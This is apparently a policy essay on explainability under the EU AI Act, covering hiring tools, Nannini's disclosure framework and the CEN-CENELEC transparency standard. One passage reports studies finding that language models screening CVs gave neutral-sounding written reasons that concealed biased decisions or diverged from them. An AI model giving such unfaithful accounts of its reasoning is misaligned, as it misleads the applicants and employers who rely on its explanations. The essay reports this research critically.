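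Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, view XAI more favourably, based on a system for intensive care units. The system uses a neural network to predict how much longer each patient will need to stay, which helps clinicians decide whom to move when beds run out. The five-person team included legal experts and two people from the company developing the system. One of them followed a clinician on the ward, and the team drew on a workshop and interviews with clinicians before choosing local post-hoc methods such as SHAP. Their example is a heatmap of the five features that most affected a prediction, hour by hour.

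Nannini and co-authors argue that such explanations can support risk management, transparency and human oversight under Articles 9, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. They do not report testing whether the heatmap improves clinicians' decisions, and they note that XAI cannot show whether a prediction is right. The two cases are compatible because XAI can be one way to meet these duties without being the only way. The hospital is a much more favourable setting for XAI than a disputed job application, because the developers and clinicians both want the clinician to spot a bad prediction.

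### Hiring tools built on language models

All four techniques are easiest to use when a model has a fixed list of features, which a language model reading a whole CV lacks. LIME and SHAP can still attribute its output to individual words, as *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) shows that word-level explanations are possible even when nobody can query the model at will. In its experiment, GPT-4.1-nano picked out IT workers from a set of synthetic CVs that also included chefs, teachers and accountants. That is much easier than choosing between similar candidates, so the result provides little evidence about how well such explanations would work for a close rejection.

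A language model can also write out its reasons for a rejected applicant, but those reasons may not match the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several commercial and open models on CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

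The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work also finds a gap between decisions and reasons. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 job roles and found that the models' decisions often diverged from their justifications. The researchers checked only whether the two were consistent, so even a model whose justifications matched its decisions might not have revealed what drove them.

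Counterfactual testing carries over best to language models. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing one detail, running the model again and comparing the results. Bordt and colleagues recommend a similar approach for auditors. An employer that passes on a language model's own explanation of a rejection without such tests has little reason to believe it is true.

### Nannini's framework for weighing disclosure against secrecy

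In his other 2024 paper, Nannini sets out the competing interests in a framework he calls TEFT (Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions). It has three groups of actors:

| Actors | Benefits they seek | Costs and risks | Possible negative impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers | Protected trade secrets, less work on explanations, less exposure to liability | A reputation for ignoring the law and people's rights | Fines if they break the rules; leaked secrets and liability for inaccurate explanations if they have to disclose |
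| Oversight bodies | Compliance with the law while still supporting innovation | Paying for auditors and AI experts | Oversight so pervasive that it discourages development; inability to judge explanations if oversight fails |
| Affected individuals and civil society | Protected rights and enough knowledge to contest a decision | Time and money spent understanding and challenging decisions | Too much information to find what matters; no way to exercise their rights if they learn too little |

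Nannini and his co-authors add that small companies may struggle to pay for compliance, and that people from disadvantaged groups may find explanations harder to get or use.

TEFT keeps the hiring example's oversight and user service contexts but treats litigation only as a liability risk, not as a separate context. It adds internal monitoring, where a company's own data scientists use explanations to find faults and improve the system. Nannini thinks these explanations can be very detailed, because the company runs little risk of exposing secrets, and that accuracy may matter less because they serve no legal purpose. The second point is doubtful, because an inaccurate explanation could lead the hiring team to blame the certificate instead of the career gap and fix the wrong thing.

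Nannini is also inconsistent about how much detail applicants need. He writes in the text that they may need more than auditors do, but in the accompanying diagram he says less detail may avoid overwhelming them. He presents TEFT as a conceptual tool that still needs testing and metrics for its costs and benefits.

The most practical part is a set of graded disclosures between full openness and secrecy:

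- *Selected parts of the model.* The company explains how particular features affect the result. In the toy case, it could disclose the penalty for career gaps and keep the other weights secret.
- *Performance figures.* It publishes the system's accuracy, how often people contest decisions and how often it revises them.
- *Anonymised case summaries.* It describes representative cases, so that applicants can see the system's limits and compare their own treatment.

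These options would give a rejected applicant useful context without revealing the formula to competitors. But under the first option, a company can choose to explain only a harmless part, a weakness that Bordt and colleagues identified. An authority could prevent this by choosing the part itself, for example by asking about career gaps.

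## From legal text to technical standard at CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

An authority inspecting the hiring tool needs some way to decide whether the software company has explained it well enough. In their two 2024 papers, Nannini and his co-authors found that the AI Act leaves several questions about this open:

- What must a company explain, and in how much detail?
- What procedure should it follow?
- Who else should take part?
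- How much more must it explain when the risk is higher?
- How can anyone measure whether an explanation is good?

The last question may be the hardest. Nannini, citing Panigutti and colleagues, says XAI has no standard framework for evaluating explanations. He also describes a compromise that he and other scholars have discussed. A company would tell everyone in advance how its system generally works, and give tailored reasons only for decisions above a set level of risk, because tailoring every explanation could become unmanageable. But somebody would have to set that level, and the Act doesn't vary its explanation requirements by risk within the high-risk category.

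Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) heard similar complaints when they interviewed eight experts about XAI and the Act for *From Regulation to Interaction*. The experts found the rules vague, thought that a good explanation depends on its context and audience, and wanted rules for specific domains. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Domain-specific rules would also depart from the current plan, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft transparency standard as "not specific to any particular sector".

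### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission sent its request for AI standards, M/593, to CEN-CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and issued an amended version, M/613, in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas that the standards should cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, and "transparency and information provisions for users".

None of the ten covers the right to explanation in Article 86. The transparency standard supports Article 13, so it can define what the software company must tell the employer. It won't settle what counts as the "main elements" of a decision, which the rejected applicant most needs to know.

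In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) said the transparency standard should define all the information that deployers need: how the system works, its strengths and limits, how well it performs, what could make it risky and how to understand its outputs. The JRC also expected the standard to set criteria for producing this information so that the intended audience can understand it.

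The JRC preferred general requirements that apply across sectors, with guidance on using them in particular settings and sector-specific additions where necessary. This would give the eight experts part of what they wanted, provided the guidance is detailed enough.

Two international documents from 2025 provide material to build on. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists both as published:

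- ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of transparency for AI systems. It gives drafters a common way to classify the information a company might disclose.
- ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for making machine learning models and AI systems explainable and interpretable.

The JRC thought the taxonomy could be a solid foundation if it covered risks to individuals and society. Drafters would still have to add requirements, because a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. For instance, a taxonomy can have an entry for known limitations without requiring the maker of a hiring tool to report that it often misreads career gaps.

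### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission issues a request with a list of the standards it wants, their requirements and deadlines. The request has an expiry date. CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, warns that after this date there is no legal framework for offering standards to the Commission.
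2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft. They join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they don't write the text.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they had 12 weeks for the standard on quality management. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment.
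4. The national members hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN-CENELEC publishes it if they approve.
5. The Commission assesses the published standard against the Act and its own request. An annex, called Annex ZA, shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

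The Commission also looks at the text before the fifth step. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

JTC 21 has fallen behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. Its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out a plan for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national bodies voted in favour of a draft at enquiry, it could then skip the formal vote, and any comments would be left for the next version. For example, if an equality body pointed out at enquiry that a draft let providers leave out error rates for women, the standard could still be published with that flaw. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary,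 and says work on the next version will begin immediately after publication.

The criteria the European Commission uses to assess standards also affect what a transparency standard can contain. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would use an existing checklist. Under its criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests and set requirements for the product instead of the company's competence or resources. These criteria suit logging well, because an inspector can easily test whether a tool records the date of every rejection. But whether a recruiter understands the tool's score depends partly on the recruiter, so the drafters may find it easier to specify what a company must disclose than to test whether anyone understands it. That would leave the question of how to measure quality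 largely unanswered.

Another criterion is that a standard should avoid interpreting the law. That is difficult when the law requires only that a system be transparent enough for its deployers, because any list of required information is an interpretation of "enough".

If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to cover the delay.

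### The transparency standard and Nannini's role in it

The transparency standard is part of prEN 18229, the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The framework had two parts in the January 2026 working documents that Nannini and colleagues used for their paper on AI agents. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By March there was a third part, on transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project notice from Serbia's standards body. The drafters later separated those two subjects as well, and the framework now has five parts:

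| Part | Subject | AI Act article | Nannini's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | No leading role listed |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | Project leader |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | Co-leader |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project leader |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | Project leader |

These roles are listed in Nannini's StandICT.eu profile. An older entry there lists him as editor of "Part II" on accuracy and robustness, under the old numbering. He has also worked on the documents that link the drafts to the Act, including Annex ZA and the assessment checklists. He writes that citation of the standards could be delayed without these documents.

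Nannini expects prEN 18229 to become the main way for providers to gain a presumption of conformity with Articles 12 to 15. He says it will particularly help small companies, which can't afford a tailored conformity assessment. He also says a "four-step transparency procedure" will give providers "concrete, verifiable design obligations rather than abstract goals". If it does, that would resolve at least the procedural question he raised in 2024.

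But he does not list the four steps, and they are not public, so readers cannot tell whether the procedure involves the people affected, varies with risk or tests the quality of explanations.

He helped draft the standard, and his account of its benefits appears in a fellowship profile under headings about the impact on small companies and society, so one would expect it to be favourable. A shared procedure would plausibly cost a small company less than working out its own, but no provider has yet used the finished standard, so there is no evidence of how much it would save.

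As of December 2026, progress on the standards is uneven:

- *Quality management.* EN 18286 is the furthest along. Its enquiry ended in January, and Portail Qualité listed it as published in July. It covers how a provider organises its compliance.
- *Risk management.* The draft went to enquiry in May, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
- *Cybersecurity.* The enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July, according to LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026), a notice from Lithuania's standards body.
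- *Logging.* Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework went to enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).
- *Human oversight.* The German enquiry on Part 3 closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body.
- *Transparency.* Portail Qualité still listed Part 2 as under development in July, and Nannini's profile treats publication of the framework as yet to come. It is unclear whether Part 2 has been through enquiry.

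An enquiry can end without the national bodies approving the draft. The Commission confirmed in February 2026 that it had not cited any standard for the AI Act, and there is no sign that it has since. The transparency standard will probably miss the end-of-2026 target. It could still be ready before the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027, but the Commission needs time to assess it after publication.

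### Explaining what an AI agent did

A standard for hiring tools also has to work for AI agents. An employer might use an agent that reads CVs, looks up records in the employer's own HR database, ranks the candidates and emails the rejections. One company may have built the underlying language model and another the agent. A rejected applicant sees only the email, and to explain her rejection, someone has to find out which step led to it and which company has the record of that step.

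The AI Act sets separate duties for an agent and the model inside it, so the company that must give an employer information about the agent may not have built the model. In their paper on agents, Nannini and colleagues list transparency across such chains of companies among the problems that the draft standards only partly address.

The paper sets out a twelve-step compliance procedure for providers. The foundational task, according to the paper, is a full inventory of the agent's actions outside its own software, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the hiring agent, this would include the database lookup, the rejection email and the applicants. The inventory would show which records an explanation of a rejection has to draw on, but it wouldn't provide the explanation itself.

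Agents can also change while in use, for example by building up a memory or adjusting to feedback. An explanation of how an agent ranked candidates in January may be wrong by March. The Act distinguishes changes the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", but the boundary is hard to draw for a system that keeps adapting. Nannini and his co-authors conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

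This is a legal argument, not the result of product testing. It depends mainly on the word "untraceable", because a provider that can't trace its system's behaviour will struggle, almost by definition, to satisfy the Act's rules on logging and transparency. An agent that changes a lot but keeps a full record of each change might still comply. The conclusion would apply to a hiring agent that learns from recruiters' feedback without recording what it has learned.

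### Whether standards bodies should make these choices

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The organisation argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It said that a few large companies dominated the work, and called for the publication of experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents.

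The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the Court's ruling on access does not apply to it. It added that publishing drafts and minutes would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. This is a reasonable reading of the case law. But by the time of the enquiry, the experts have already made most of the choices, and under the emergency measures a valid comment may have to wait for the next version. Secrecy also restricts the experts. The paper on agents, whose first author leads the transparency standard, could describe the unfinished drafts only by their general scope because their content was confidential.

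The Commission had no official statistics on industry influence and cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint because the results are behind a login, the label "independent" doesn't show who an expert's clients are, and a headcount doesn't show who has the most influence over the text.

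The Commission also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. AI providers could not take part if the Commission applied the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. The need for their knowledge is a good reason not to exclude them, but it doesn't justify keeping their experts' employers secret, because an expert could declare her employer and still take part.

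Groups that might speak for the applicant do take part. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, participates actively. The EU helps fund some of this work. ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such organisations to contribute.

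A deeper objection is that some of these choices are value judgments rather than technical decisions. For example, how much a software company must disclose about its tool's errors for women or older applicants depends on how one weighs those applicants' interests against the company's. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law, so it matters which choices count as technical.

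The Commission's decisions show that the boundary is real. It refused to accept an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" means something different in each. The JRC explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. So a management standard contained a judgement about whose risks matter, as the critics would expect. The refusal also supports the Commission's claim that its review is a safeguard.

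The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was only partly satisfied with the Commission's reply. In April 2026 she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and participant lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

In her decision of 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. She made this request public on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency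 around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The suggestions also come late for the first version of the transparency standard, which the experts have largely drafted in private. They may make more difference to later versions.
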